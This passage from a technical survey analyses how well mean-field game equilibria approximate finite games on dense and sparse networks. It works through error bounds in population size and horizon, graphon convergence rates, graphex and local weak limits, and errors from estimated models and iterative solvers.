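where M bounds the size of the actions. The graphon needs no continuity. But the bound is loose. In the matching game on a coin-toss network of 10,000 players, C is about 5.7 and the cut norm can be as large as about 0.01, so the bound is 0.57 for actions between 0 and 1. The actual distance is zero, since the only equilibrium of both games is for everyone to choose 0.

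Isolated players are exceptions in this theorem too, but in a different way. If the target in the matching game is changed from Z_i to 1/4 + Z_i, the limit equilibrium on a coin-toss network is for everyone to choose 1/2. A player without links chooses 1/4 in the exact equilibrium, however large N is. It has nothing to gain by deviating, but its action stays 1/4 away from the limit action. This adds only 1/(4√N) to the root-mean-square distance, or 0.0025 for 10,000 players.

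The theorem does not apply to games with finitely many actions, such as the game of protection, because a payoff on a finite set of actions cannot be strongly concave in this sense. The theorem's equilibria also differ from equilibria in own-state policies. Each player chooses an entire course of actions, which may depend on the random events of the game, and the others' courses stay fixed when that player deviates. When players use own-state policies, one player's deviation can change the others' states and, through them, their later actions.

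## How the error depends on population size and horizon

Cui and Koeppl's theorem guarantees near-optimality once N exceeds some N′, but it does not show how to compute N′. Amini and colleagues describe the earlier discrete-time results as asymptotic, and their own theorem is asymptotic too. To tell whether a city of 100,000 people is large enough, one needs an error bound in terms of N, the number of stages and the constants of the game.

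### The error from randomness

In the proof that the finite population stays close to the mean-field limit, each stage adds an error of 2/√N from the players' random moves, an error of order 1/N from the sampled policies, and an error proportional to the network's distance from its graphon.

The 1/√N rate cannot be improved if rewards are only Lipschitz. Suppose each player starts on the left or the right with probability 1/2 and then decides whether to bet. The bet pays |m − 1/2|, where m is the fraction of players who started on the left. In the limit, m = 1/2, so the bet pays nothing and never betting is optimal. In the finite game, the bet pays about 0.4/√N on average, so a player who never bets could gain an average of about 0.04 by betting when there are 100 players, and about 0.004 when there are 10,000.

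If the bet paid (m − 1/2)² instead, the gain would be only 1/(4N). When rewards are smooth, surpluses and shortfalls cancel on average, so only their squares matter. The corner in |m − 1/2| prevents this cancellation.

### How far a network is from its graphon

The convergence assumption allows the networks to converge arbitrarily slowly. For example, if players are linked with probability 1/2 + 1/ln N, the networks converge to the constant graphon 1/2, but their distance from it is still about 0.11 for 10,000 players and 0.07 for a million. The error from randomness is negligible by comparison.

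A Lipschitz graphon gives a much better rate if the links are independent. Let player i have the label i/N, and link players i and j with probability W(i/N, j/N). The operator norm is the largest weighted sum of the link errors when each player has a weight of 1 or −1 in its row and another in its column. For one choice of weights, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this sum reaches r by exp(−N²r²). There are 4ᴺ choices, so the probability that any of them reaches r is at most 4ᴺ exp(−N²r²), which is negligible for r = 1.2/√N when N is large. Replacing W by its value at the corner of each cell adds at most L_W/N, and the missing links from players to themselves add at most 1/N. With probability close to 1, therefore,

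‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1} ≤ 1.2/√N + (L_W + 1)/N.

For 10,000 players and the graphon 1 − xy, this is about 0.012. The links of uniform and ranked attachment networks are also independent, so these networks converge at the same rate. Random labels typically differ from i/N by an amount of order 1/√N, which changes the constant but not the rate.

No unweighted network can approach the constant graphon 1/2 faster than order 1/√N. If a coin toss sets each player's weight to 1 or −1, each row's error is a sum of N terms of size 1/(2N) with random signs. The average size of this sum is about 0.4/√N, whatever the network.

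The known bound for general graphons is far weaker. Cui and Koeppl rely on a sampling lemma from László Lovász's book *Large Networks and Graph Limits* (2012) to generate convergent networks for their experiments. By this lemma, the cut norm after the best renumbering of the players is at most 22/√(log N) with high probability. This bound falls below 0.1 only when N exceeds 2^48,000. A general graphon can have structure at arbitrarily fine scales, which even a very large sample may fail to reveal.

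The guaranteed rate is slower for individual players. If the average row error is d, Markov's inequality guarantees that at most a share √d of players have a row error above √d. For d = 1.2/√N, √d is 0.11 with 10,000 players and 0.035 with a million. When links are independent, bounding each row separately lowers the error bound to about 0.037 and 0.005, respectively, and covers every player.

### How the error grows from stage to stage

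The population error a_t obeys a recursion of the form

a_{t+1} ≤ A + B a_t, with A = 2/√N + s L_P ‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1} + c/N and B = 1 + s L_P,

where s is the number of states. Since a_0 is at most A, applying the recursion t times gives

a_t ≤ A (1 + B + … + Bᵗ) = A (Bᵗ⁺¹ − 1)/(B − 1).

B exceeds 1 whenever players' movements depend on their neighbours, so the bound grows geometrically with the horizon.

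In the epidemic with 10,000 players, where A = 0.06 and B = 5, the bound rises from 0.16 at time 1 to 0.86 at time 2 and 4.36 at time 3. But a_t compares averages of functions between −1 and 1, so it can never exceed 2, and the bound is useless from time 3 onwards. Multiplying the population by 100 divides the bound by 10, which keeps it below a given level for only one or two more time steps. In the epidemic that Cui and Koeppl simulated, B is 4.2 and there are 50 decision times. The recursion guarantees an error below 0.1 at the last decision time only if there are more than 10⁶⁴ players.

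By contrast, the true error grows little in the 10,000-player epidemic. The standard deviation of the infected share rises only from 0.0049 at the start to 0.0056 at time 3. An error in the infected share shrinks by 40 per cent in the first stage, and old errors keep shrinking while each stage adds new ones.

One reason for the difference is the 1 in B, which assumes that a player's present state fully determines its next one. In the epidemic, a player's state at time 0 changes its probability of being infected at time 1 by only 0.3. In general, let κ be the largest such effect under the limit policy, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between two next-state distributions. Every label carries the same total mass in the finite game and in the limit, so only the variation of a test function between states can cause an error, and one stage multiplies this variation by at most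 κ. The recursion therefore holds with

B = κ + s L_P.

If B is less than 1, a_t never exceeds A/(1 − B), however long the game lasts. This condition requires that the effect of each player's past fades quickly and that players respond only weakly to their neighbours.

### Explicit bounds for identical players

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out such bounds for identical players, with all constants. They express them through the number L, the largest factor by which one stage can stretch the distance between two population distributions when everyone uses the same policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no player's gain from deviation exceeds a constant times

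- T²/√N when L < 1,
- T³/√N when L = 1,
- T² Lᵀ/√N when L > 1.

One power of T comes from adding up the rewards and another from the deviating player's own path, which drifts a little further from its limit at every stage.

Even when L = 1, a small error bound can require many players. Suppose an epidemic lasts 50 stages and infected players recover with probability 0.5 per stage. A healthy player either protects itself completely or catches the disease with probability equal to half the infected share of the population. Rewards depend only on the player's own state and action. No stage can increase the difference between two populations, so L = 1, and the constants of Yardim and colleagues give a bound of about 27,700/√N. A player can earn at most 50 in total. Guaranteeing that nobody could gain more than 5 would require about 31 million players.

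### Discounted games

When the game never ends and a reward at time t counts γᵗ times its value, Cui and Koeppl ignore everything after a cut-off time T. From then on, the payoffs in the finite game and the limit can differ by at most 2Mγᵀ/(1 − γ), where M bounds the rewards. This is below ε/2 if

T > ln(ε(1 − γ)/(4M)) / ln γ.

For M = 1 and ε = 0.1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the cut-off from 57 stages to 826. A finite cut-off is enough for an asymptotic theorem, but a bound that grows geometrically over 826 stages has no practical use.

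A better estimate weighs the growth of errors against the discounting. If errors grow like Bᵗ/√N, their discounted sum is a constant divided by √N as long as γB < 1. If γB > 1, the errors grow faster than the discounting shrinks them, and they reach their maximum size after about ln √N / ln B stages. Rewards from then on have a total weight proportional to

N^(−ln(1/γ)/(2 ln B)),

and this becomes the rate of the bound. For γ = 0.9 and B = 2, halving the bound takes about 9,000 times as many players. At the rate 1/√N it takes four times as many.

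### A game in which the limit policy fails

Geometric growth in the error is sometimes real rather than an artefact of the proof. Yardim and colleagues constructed a game with six states and two actions in which small errors multiply until the mean-field limit is no longer a good approximation.

At even times, every player is on the left or on the right and chooses action A or B. It then spends one stage in a holding state that records its side and its action, collects a reward there, and draws a new side. If x is the fraction of players who were on the left, everyone goes left with probability

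1/2 + 8(x − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1. A player's own side and action have no effect on this draw.

The main part of a player's reward is the fraction of players on its own side if it chose A, or on the other side if it chose B, divided by the larger of the two fractions. This part equals 1 for both actions when the sides are equal. Small additional terms make the limit equilibrium unique.

In the limit, half the players start on each side, so x = 1/2 and the split stays even forever. The equilibrium policy chooses A and B with probability 1/2 each. With 10,000 players, the initial split is typically off by about 0.005. This error grows to about 0.04 after two stages and about 0.32 after four. Under the formula, all the players then move to the same side and stay there. With a million players, reaching that point takes about two stages longer.

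Once everybody is on one side, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives nothing. Every two stages, a player who always chooses A earns 1, while one who follows the limit policy earns 1/2 on average. In a game of 200 stages with 10,000 players, switching to A gains nearly 50, and no player could earn more than 100 in total. The rigorous lower bound on the gain is smaller, because it allows for populations that take longer to end up on one side. It is about 22 with 10,000 players and 16 with a trillion, if the additional reward terms are negligible.

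Yardim and colleagues prove that in this game every player's gain from deviation is at least proportional to T unless N is at least of order 2ᵀ. The limit policy therefore stays exploitable once the horizon exceeds order log N. This is consistent with the asymptotic theorem, which holds the horizon fixed as N grows. Allowing for exceptional players would not make the policy nearly optimal for the rest, since all players can gain equally.

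The game with identical players is a special case of the network game, in which the network is complete and W = 1. The two differ only by 1/N, because a player's own state counts towards m_t but not towards its neighbourhood aggregate. The complete network has no unusual rows, its distance from its graphon is 1/N, and the limit policy is the same at every label. The limit policy still fails in long games, so no condition on the network alone can rule out exponential dependence on the horizon.

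Good policies may still exist in such a game. The proof suggests that under a different policy, which doesn't change over time, each player can gain at most order (log N)/T per stage by deviating. The limit equilibrium does not give this policy because the population never collapses to one side in the limit.

A variant of the game has discounted rewards and equilibria in which the population distribution stays constant. For any discount factor γ between 1/√2 and 1, a player can gain at least order N^(−log₂(1/γ)) by deviating. This agrees with the estimate for discounted games when errors double every two stages, so that B = √2. For γ = 0.99, the exponent is about −0.0145, and N raised to this power is still 0.82 for a million players. By contrast, if no stage amplifies differences between populations, Yardim and colleagues obtain an upper bound of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N.

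### What keeps the error small

Errors cannot multiply if the population affects rewards but not movements. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) gives a short proof for this case with identical players. The other players' states are then independent, and a deviating player moves exactly as it would in the limit, so the only error is in the rewards. If these are Lipschitz, the gain from deviation is at most

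2T L_r (√((s − 1)/N) + 2/N),

which grows only in proportion to the horizon. With two states, 50 stages, L_r = 1 and 10,000 players, it is about 1. On a network one also has to add the player's row error at each stage, but this error does not multiply either.

Where movements do depend on the population, later papers obtain good rates by limiting how strong this dependence can be. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) assumes that the product of an interaction constant L and the horizon T stays below a fixed number c. Then (1 + L)ᵀ is at most eᶜ, and only a factor of T² remains. The assumption becomes stricter as the game gets longer. For c = 1 and 50 stages, L must be below 0.02.

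*Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) considers players who act in batches while the others stay idle. It proves that, under a contraction condition, a player's gain from deviating is at most of order 1/√N. The condition requires larger batches when idle players respond more strongly to the population. If idle players do not respond at all, batches of one are enough. If active players respond too strongly, the condition fails for every batch size.

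In *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yardim and He (2024) relax the assumption that players are identical. They average an arbitrary finite game over its players to obtain a symmetric one, then solve the mean-field limit of that symmetric game. If each player's transition probabilities differ from the averaged ones by at most α, and each player's rewards by at most β, then each player's gain from deviating is of order 1/√N + α + β.

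This bound works well when players' own rules differ slightly, but it can be poor for networks. The definition of α allows any arrangement of the other players' states, even one in which the infected players are exactly one player's neighbours in a coin-toss network. If a player's infected aggregate is also its probability of infection, α is at least about 0.5 for every N. Graphon theorems avoid this problem because they only require the links to fit the population that the limit policy produces.

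### What simulations have tested

Cui and Koeppl simulated two games with 50 decision times. In the epidemic game, every player starts infected with probability 1/2. An infected player loses 2 per stage and recovers with probability 0.2. A healthy player can give up 0.5 for complete protection, and otherwise catches the disease with probability 0.8 times its infected aggregate.

In the investment game, firms sell products with a quality x between 0 and 9. A firm earns 0.3x/(1 + S), where S is its neighbours' total quality divided by the population size. It can pay 2 for a (9 − x)/10 chance of raising its quality by one. Neighbours affect a firm's profits but not its quality, so errors can multiply only in the epidemic.

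The experiments used five sequences of random networks from each of three graphons for each game. In both games and on all three graphons, the largest gap between a player's average payoff and its payoff in the limit shrank as the number of players N grew to 100. The gap oscillated somewhat because the networks were random.

The search for best deviations is intractable, and estimating all players' payoffs at once also becomes noisier as N grows. If a payoff has a standard deviation of 10, for instance, averaging the 10,000 runs at each size leaves a standard error of 0.1. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 0.27, even if every player's true gap is zero. If the measured gap still shrinks as N grows, that is good evidence that payoffs under the prescribed policy converge.

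Cui and Koeppl calculated how much a player could gain by deviating in the limit game, where each player's best reply is easy to find. In the investment game, the average gain was about 2 for a policy found by reinforcement learning and more than 30 for one that chose actions at random. These figures measure how close the computed policy is to a limit equilibrium, not how much a player in a network of 100 could gain by deviating.

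Simulations could bound those gains without finding the best deviation. Testing a few simple alternatives, such as never taking precautions, would give a lower bound on what a player can gain. For an upper bound, one could measure how far each player's aggregate differs from its limit and add the small effect that a deviating player has on the others. The payoff comparison then covers every deviation at once, without using a recursion to estimate the error.

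In the simulated epidemic, this upper bound is about 4,900 times the average error in the player's infected aggregate. With 100 players, random fluctuations alone cause an error of about 0.03, which gives a bound of 147. This bound is useless because payoffs in the game can differ by at most 125. The bound guarantees a gain of at most 5 only if the error is no more than about 0.001, which requires on the order of 100,000 players.

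## Networks with few connections per player

The analysis so far assumes that a typical player is linked to a fixed share of the population, so each player's number of neighbours doubles when the population does. In most real networks, the number of neighbours hardly changes as the population grows. People in a city of ten million, for example, do not have a hundred times as many friends as people in a city of 100,000.

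### When the aggregate vanishes

If each player has about 100 neighbours regardless of N, links fill about 1 per cent of the unit square for 10,000 players and 0.01 per cent for a million. The step graphon W_N is zero everywhere else, so it converges to the graphon W = 0. The entries of a player's aggregate sum to about 100/N, which also tends to zero. In the limit game, a disease that spreads through 100 contacts per person would therefore cause no new infections.

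The remedy is to divide by the link density as well. Let ρ_N be the share of all pairs of players that have a link, and define the aggregate as

G_t^i = (1/(Nρ_N)) Σ_j ξ_ij δ(X_t^j).

Since Nρ_N is the average number of neighbours, the entries now add up to about 1 for an average player and to 3 for a player with three times as many links. The networks converge if ‖W_N/ρ_N − W‖_□ → 0.

Averaging still works if Nρ_N grows without bound, however slowly. Let ρ_N = 1/√N, and let each neighbour be infected independently with probability 0.4. With 10,000 players, an average player has 100 neighbours, and its infected aggregate has a standard deviation of 0.049. With a million players, an average player has 1,000 neighbours, and the standard deviation is 0.015. A deviator's weight in a neighbour's aggregate falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The errors shrink more slowly than in a dense network because they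 depend on the number of neighbours.

If the number of neighbours stays bounded, even the rescaled networks fail to converge to the obvious limit. For example, if every player has four neighbours chosen without any pattern, W should be 1. But repeatedly picking a player from those who remain and discarding its neighbours yields a set of at least N/5 players with no links among themselves. Using this set as both S and T gives a discrepancy of at least 1/25 for every N.

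### Unbounded graphons

Fabian and colleagues built a theory of games on these rescaled networks in 2023. The function W_N/ρ_N takes the value 1/ρ_N wherever there is a link, so its limit need not stay below 1. They use Lᵖ graphons, which are symmetric functions W on the unit square for which the integral of |W|ᵖ is finite. Their main example is

W(x, y) = (1 − a)² (xy)^(−a), with 0 < a < 1.

For a = 1/2, a player with label x has 1/(2√x) times the average number of links. That is half the average at x = 1, five times at x = 0.01 and fifty times at x = 0.0001. The share of players with more than k times the average is 1/(4k²), so the number of links per player follows a power law, with a few hubs and many players who have few links. To draw such a network, one gives the players random labels and links each pair with probability ρ_N W(x, y), capped at 1.

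The theorem on finite games gives the same (ε, p) guarantee as Cui and Koeppl's under nearly the same assumptions, except that the rescaled networks, rather than the original ones, must converge. The average number of neighbours must tend to infinity, because otherwise the required limit does not exist.

The Lipschitz condition on the graphon rules out much of what is new about Lᵖ graphons, because a function that is Lipschitz on the unit square, or on each of finitely many blocks, is bounded. The power-law graphon is infinite at label 0, so Fabian and colleagues construct a version with a cutoff, in which all labels below some c have the connections of label c. For a = 1/2 and c = 0.01, this roughly halves the links of the best-connected 1 per cent of players, who hold 10 per cent of all link ends without the cutoff. They report that the cutoff makes no qualitative difference and consider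 it realistic, since real networks often follow a power law only in part of their range. The theorem still covers sparse networks whose hubs have at most a fixed multiple of the average number of links.

### What changes in the proof

In a dense network, a player's aggregate is a population average of a function with values between 0 and 1, so the theorem about population averages covers it. After rescaling for a sparse network, the function can take values up to 1/ρ_N. With 10,000 players and ρ_N = 0.01, M is 1/ρ_N = 100, and the old bound 2M/√N on the random error becomes 2 × 100/100 = 2, which is too large to be useful.

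Fabian and colleagues add a lemma that uses the fact that this function is zero except at the player's own neighbours. Only 100 players contribute to the average, each with weight 0.01, so the standard deviation is at most √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. In general, it is at most of order 1/√(Nρ_N).

The lemma also states that the average converges for any group of players of this size, even one whose share of the population tends to zero. This is false in general. A counterexample is the epidemic that illustrated the population's convergence, changed so that healthy players catch the disease with probability equal to half their rescaled infected aggregate. In the limit, 32 per cent of the population are again infected at time 1. If a group whose share of the population tends to zero has no connections, the rescaled networks still converge, but only the 20 per cent of the group who start infected and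 fail to recover are infected at time 1, for every N. The proof relies on the row error being small at almost every label when its average tends to zero, but that average can tend to zero while the error stays large throughout so small a group.

The theorem only needs the claim to hold for the neighbourhoods of most players, and this part looks repairable. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the players have unusual links, but each has no more links than the average player. Together they hold at most 0.1 per cent of all link ends, so at most 1 per cent of players can have a number of unusual neighbours equal to a tenth or more of the average number of neighbours. One can exclude these players too, and repeat the count at each stage.

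The paper's experiments used only randomly generated networks. It used a real network of 3,892 Facebook pages, with about 17,500 links, to compare numbers of neighbours. The Facebook network and a power-law network of the same size both had some hubs, whereas every player in an Erdős–Rényi network with as many links had fewer than 30 neighbours. In one of the simulated games, computer owners decide whether to pay for defence against a virus that spreads along links. The best-connected owners defend themselves, and infection jumps at the label where defence stops being worthwhile. With ρ_N = N^(−0.51), the gap between the simulated and predicted distributions of states, averaged over 100 networks at each size, shrank as N grew. It shrank more slowly when the exponent was close to 0 or to −1.

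### Four neighbours

If every player has four neighbours, each infected independently with probability 0.4, the share of a player's neighbours who are infected is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. This share has mean 0.4 and standard deviation √(0.24/4), or about 0.24, whether there are a hundred players or a billion.

This can make the limit policy wrong for everyone. Suppose protection costs 0.19, and an unprotected player loses the square of the infected share among its neighbours. If the limit replaces this share with its mean, 0.4, the loss is 0.16, so nobody buys protection. But with four neighbours, the true expected loss is 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22. Every player could then gain 0.03 by protecting itself, however large N is, so excluding a few players does not help. With d neighbours, the expected loss is 0.16 + 0.24/d, and the limit policy becomes correct once d exceeds 8.

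If the loss were equal to the share of neighbours who are infected, only the mean share would matter to a player who cannot see its neighbours, but a player who can see them would still have an advantage. When protection costs 0.45, the limit policy is not to buy it. A player who instead buys it only when at least two neighbours are infected saves 0.077 on average, and this saving does not shrink as the population grows.

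A player's own past also becomes informative about its neighbours. Suppose a healthy player catches the disease with probability equal to the infected share among its neighbours. Once infected, it should raise its estimate of that earlier share from 0.4 to 0.22/0.4 = 0.55, because infection is more likely when more neighbours are infected. Own-state policies do not use this evidence, although they lose nothing in the dense limit.

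### A core and a periphery

Many networks contain both hubs, whose neighbourhoods average out, and players with too few links for this to happen. *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2024) treats the two groups differently. It replaces the graphon with a graphex, a function W(α, β) whose labels run from 0 to infinity. Players with higher labels have fewer links. As the network grows, a player with a fixed label gains neighbours, but more and more players with high labels acquire a first link and enter the network. In one power-law case, about half of the players in a very large network have a single neighbour and an eighth have two, even though the average number of neighbours tends to infinity.

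Players with labels below a cutoff form the core. They have so many neighbours that their aggregates are deterministic in the limit. Players in the periphery have k neighbours, almost all of them in the core, and their aggregates remain random. Since the periphery has no influence on the core in the limit, one can first find an equilibrium for the core, then find the best policy for peripheral players for each k, averaging rewards and transition probabilities over the possible neighbourhoods. In the four-neighbour game, this averaging gives the correct loss of 0.22.

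Fabian and colleagues prove an (ε, p) guarantee for each group separately. A single guarantee for the whole population would be too weak, because the core's share of the players can tend to zero, so the exceptions could include the entire core.

Their computation further simplifies the periphery by redrawing each player's neighbourhood at every stage. In their epidemic, an infected player recovers with probability 0.05 per stage, so an infected neighbour stays infected for 20 stages on average. The computed policy does not account for this persistence, so it may not be the best one for the actual game.

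The predictions were tested on eight real networks, most of them online social networks, with an epidemic lasting 500 stages. The table compares the hybrid model with the Lᵖ model, which gives every player the policy for players with very many neighbours. The errors are the average gaps, in percentage points, between the predicted and simulated shares of players infected.

| Network | Players | Average number of neighbours | Error, Lᵖ model | Error, hybrid model |
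|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosper | 89,269 | 74 | 2.66 | 0.53 |
| Livemocha | 104,103 | 42 | 4.46 | 2.57 |
| Dogster | 426,820 | 40 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Pokec | 1.6 million | 28 | 6.26 | 2.14 |
| Flickr | 2.3 million | 20 | 16.90 | 3.57 |
| Facebook | 46,952 | 8 | 16.22 | 2.90 |
| Brightkite | 58,228 | 7 | 17.07 | 1.37 |
| Hyves | 1.4 million | 4 | 21.94 | 5.07 |

The Lᵖ model's error depends far more on how many neighbours each player has than on the size of the population. Hyves has about 16 times as many players as Prosper, yet its error is eight times as large. The hybrid model does better on every network, though in an epidemic with lasting immunity its error reached 13.57 points on the Facebook network. These figures concern the population's behaviour. The experiments did not measure how much a player on a real network could gain by deviating.

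### A random player's surroundings as the limit

Graphexes, like Lᵖ graphons, require the average number of neighbours to tend to infinity. If it stays bounded, a different kind of limit is needed, based on the network within k links of a player chosen uniformly at random, called the root. A sequence of networks converges in the local weak sense if, for every k, the probability distribution of this neighbourhood converges. *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2026) gives the standard example, the Erdős–Rényi network with link probability d/N. For d = 4, the root's number of neighbours approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 4, and the expected number of triangles through the root is about 32/N. Within any fixed distance of the root, the network therefore looks like a random tree. About 1.8 per cent of the players have no neighbours, and the limit includes them, whereas in a dense network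 their share would have to tend to zero.

The number of neighbours alone does not determine the limit. Almost every player on a large square grid has four neighbours, and the limit is an infinite grid. Two neighbours of the same player often share another neighbour there, which never happens on a tree.

A probability distribution over rooted networks, with a state attached to every player, replaces the deterministic aggregate. The root player's aggregate is random, and its distribution depends on the neighbours' own neighbourhoods, and so on. After t stages, the root's state can depend on the initial state of any player within t links. For this reason, as *Sparse Mean Field Load Balancing in Large Localized Queueing Systems* (2023) notes, one cannot reduce the system exactly to a single representative player and its distribution.

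Even when each player has few neighbours, the share of the whole population in each state can become deterministic as the network grows. Two players chosen at random from a large sparse network are usually far apart, so their states are nearly independent. In *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025) prove that if the networks converge in a suitable local weak sense, the distribution of states among players with k neighbours converges for each k. For players with a common objective, they also show that the best of finitely many candidate policies in the limit is the best in every sufficiently large network. This result does not address a player who deviates for its own benefit.

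Computing the limit exactly is impractical because the number of possible neighbourhoods grows exponentially. Fabian and colleagues approximate it by treating each neighbour as a random draw in which a player with k neighbours is k times as likely to be drawn as a player with one. This weighting matters a great deal in a power-law network. If the share of players with k neighbours is proportional to k^(−2.5), about 4 per cent of players have more than five neighbours, but these players make up a third of all neighbours.

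In a game simulated on a YouTube network of 3.2 million players, each player chooses a colour and tries to avoid colours close to their neighbours'. The error in the predicted distribution of colours was 38.52 per cent for the Lᵖ model, 8.76 per cent for the graphex model and 0.19 per cent for the new approximation. For an epidemic on the same network, the errors were 22.94, 6.43 and 3.53 per cent respectively.

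### Games in which influence fades with distance

For competing players, Lacker and Soret studied games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs* (2020). They expected the limit on sparse networks to be the equilibrium of a game on the infinite limiting graph. In their games a player's equilibrium action depends on players far away, and they suggested letting each player respond only to those within a chosen distance. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2026) proves results about both the limit and these local strategies for a broad class of games.

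Each player in the model chooses a real-valued course of action over time. The player's payoff depends on this course, on the average z_i of its neighbours' courses and on its own characteristics θ_i, which may include random shocks. Here the average is taken by dividing by the player's own number of neighbours, which must be finite but need not be bounded across players. As in the dense games, the payoff is strongly concave in the player's own course, with constant γ, and its slope in that course changes by at most ℓ times any change in z_i. The condition for a unique equilibrium is q = ℓ/γ < 1, on both finite and infinite networks. It no longer involves an eigenvalue, because the average over a player's neighbours never changes by more than the largest change in any one player's course.

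In one example, each player chooses a number a_i between 0 and 1 and receives −(a_i − (θ_i + z_i)/2)²/2, where θ_i is the player's taste, also between 0 and 1, and z_i is the average of its neighbours' numbers. The best reply is halfway between θ_i and z_i, so q = 1/2. Everyone starts at 0, and in each round all players switch to their best replies. After one round a player's number depends only on its own taste, and after k rounds it depends on tastes up to k − 1 links away. Each round multiplies the largest distance from equilibrium by at most q, so after k rounds that distance is at most qᵏM, where M bounds the size of the actions.

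Changing the characteristics of players k or more links away can therefore move a player's equilibrium action by at most 2qᵏM. In the example, this bound halves with each link. On a long line of players, the actual influence falls faster, to about 27 per cent of its previous size with each link. If the characteristics are independent, the correlation between the actions of two small groups of players also falls exponentially with the distance between the groups.

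This requires q < 1. If players only want to match their neighbours' average, q = 1. Suppose such players form a line, with the left end fixed at 0 and the right end at 1. The players in between then choose evenly spaced numbers, and changing the right end to 0 moves the middle player from 1/2 to 0, however long the line is.

Since distant players matter little, each player can work out its action from local information. It solves the game among the players within k links, as if everyone further away chose 0, and uses its own action from that solution. Neuman and Tuschmann show that this action is within δ = 2qᵏM of its action in the full equilibrium. To bound the gain from deviation, they compare payoffs much as Cui and Koeppl do, but with the full equilibrium in place of the limit game. If the payoff changes by at most L_a times any change in the player's own action and L_z times any change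 in its neighbours' average, no player can gain more than

ε_k = 2qᵏM (L_a + 2L_z).

The term L_z appears twice because the neighbours' average differs from its equilibrium value both when the player deviates and when it does not. The bound holds for every player because each player uses its actual neighbourhood. The network does not have to be close to any limit.

In the example, M = 1, L_a = 1 and L_z = 1/2 over the values that can occur, so ε_k = 4/2ᵏ, and k = 9 guarantees a gain below 0.01. On a square grid, a player must then know the tastes and links of the 181 players within nine links, itself included. In a tree where everyone has four neighbours, that number is 39,365, so in a random network of 10,000 players "local" information would cover practically everyone. The general bound is looser than necessary for quadratic payoffs, because a small error in the action lowers the payoff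 only by the square of the error. For these payoffs k = 5 is enough, which means 61 players on the grid and 485 in the tree.

Players inside any region of the network can also recover their equilibrium actions exactly if they know the equilibrium actions of the region's outermost players. With those outermost actions held fixed, repeated best replies inside the region converge to the equilibrium of the whole game, because everything outside the region affects its interior only through the outermost players.

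If the networks and the players' characteristics converge in the local weak sense, a random player's surroundings, including the equilibrium actions of the players in them, converge to those in the equilibrium of the infinite game. In dense networks, near-optimal policies can be far from every exact equilibrium when players match one another too closely. The condition q < 1 rules this out in networks with few connections per player.

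These games have the same restrictions as those in Neuman and Tuschmann's work on dense networks. Players cannot choose from a finite set of actions, and the others' courses of action stay fixed when one player deviates. The model can include states that follow linear equations, but infection follows nonlinear ones. None of these theorems therefore bounds how much a player can gain by deviating in an epidemic among self-interested players who each have four contacts.

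## When the limit, the labels or the policy are only estimated

Cui and Koeppl's theorem on finite games assumes a known graphon, correctly labelled players and an exact equilibrium of the limit game. In practice, we often have only an estimated graphon, guessed labels and a policy from a computation stopped after finitely many rounds. A larger population does not by itself remove these errors, so we have to add them to the error from having finitely many players.

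### Where each error enters

Suppose a computation returns a policy for every label, and player i, whose correct label is i/N, receives the policy for label a_i. Call this policy πⁱ. Four payoffs matter when the player uses some policy π:

- F_i(π) is its payoff in the finite game, when all others use the policies they received.
- C_i(π) is the payoff of label i/N in the limit, with the true graphon, against the population that those same policies produce.
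- C_i′(π) is the payoff of label a_i in the limit, with the true graphon, against the population that would result if every label used its own computed policy.
- C_i″(π) is the payoff of label a_i in the estimated model, against the distributions that the computation found.

Adding and subtracting these payoffs, as in the original comparison, gives

gain_i ≤ 2 sup |F_i − C_i| + 2 sup |C_i − C_i′| + 2 sup |C_i′ − C_i″| + max over π of [C_i″(π) − C_i″(πⁱ)],

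where each supremum is over all policies. In order, the terms are the finite-population error, the labelling error, the estimation error and the solution error. The first comes from the two outer brackets of the original comparison and, for all but a small share of players, tends to zero as N grows. The other three replace the zero in the middle bracket. (Even with correct labels, the second term contains the small error from sampling the policy at N labels.)

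Errors in the rewards and transitions add up over time. If the estimated rewards are wrong by at most e_r, and the estimated transition probabilities from any state by at most e_P in total, the bound on the gain rises by

2T e_r + M T(T − 1) e_P,

even before we count the effect on the population. In Cui and Koeppl's epidemic game, using an infection rate of 0.81 instead of 0.8 could add about 61 to the bound, when payoffs can differ by at most 125. The true effect is probably much smaller, since the bound assumes that the errors never cancel or fade.

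### Computing the limit equilibrium

Cui and Koeppl solve the limit game by dividing the labels into classes and alternating between the backward recursion, which gives each class's best policy, and the forward equation, which gives the resulting population. The iteration converges if each full round shrinks the distance between any two populations by at least a fixed factor, but many games lack this property.

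The game of protection is one of them. If everyone starts by protecting themselves with probability 1/2, label α has an exposure of 0.5 − 0.25α. This exceeds the protection cost of 0.3125 for labels below 0.75, so they protect themselves in the next round. Exposure is then at most 0.25, so nobody protects themselves in the round after that. From then on, the rounds alternate between everybody protecting themselves and nobody doing so, and the iteration never reaches the equilibrium, in which the labels below 0.5 protect themselves.

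Softmax policies change less abruptly. If the players' probabilities of staying unprotected change by h in root mean square, their exposures change by at most 0.774h, because the largest eigenvalue of the graphon 1 − xy is 0.774. At temperature η, the new probabilities change by at most 1/(4η) times the change in exposures. The iteration therefore converges whenever η is above 0.774/4, or about 0.194.

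This also introduces a bias. At η = 0.2, the iteration settles on a population in which players with label 0, the best-connected, stay unprotected with probability 0.31. Such a player could gain about 0.05 by always protecting itself. More rounds or more players would not remove this solution error.

Convergence requires only a high enough temperature, so in their experiments Cui and Koeppl chose the lowest one at which the results stopped fluctuating. In the epidemic game, that temperature was 0.3 for the ranked attachment graphon and about 0.1 for the other two. The investment game needed no smoothing on either attachment graphon. The division into classes adds another solution error, which vanishes as the classes become finer.

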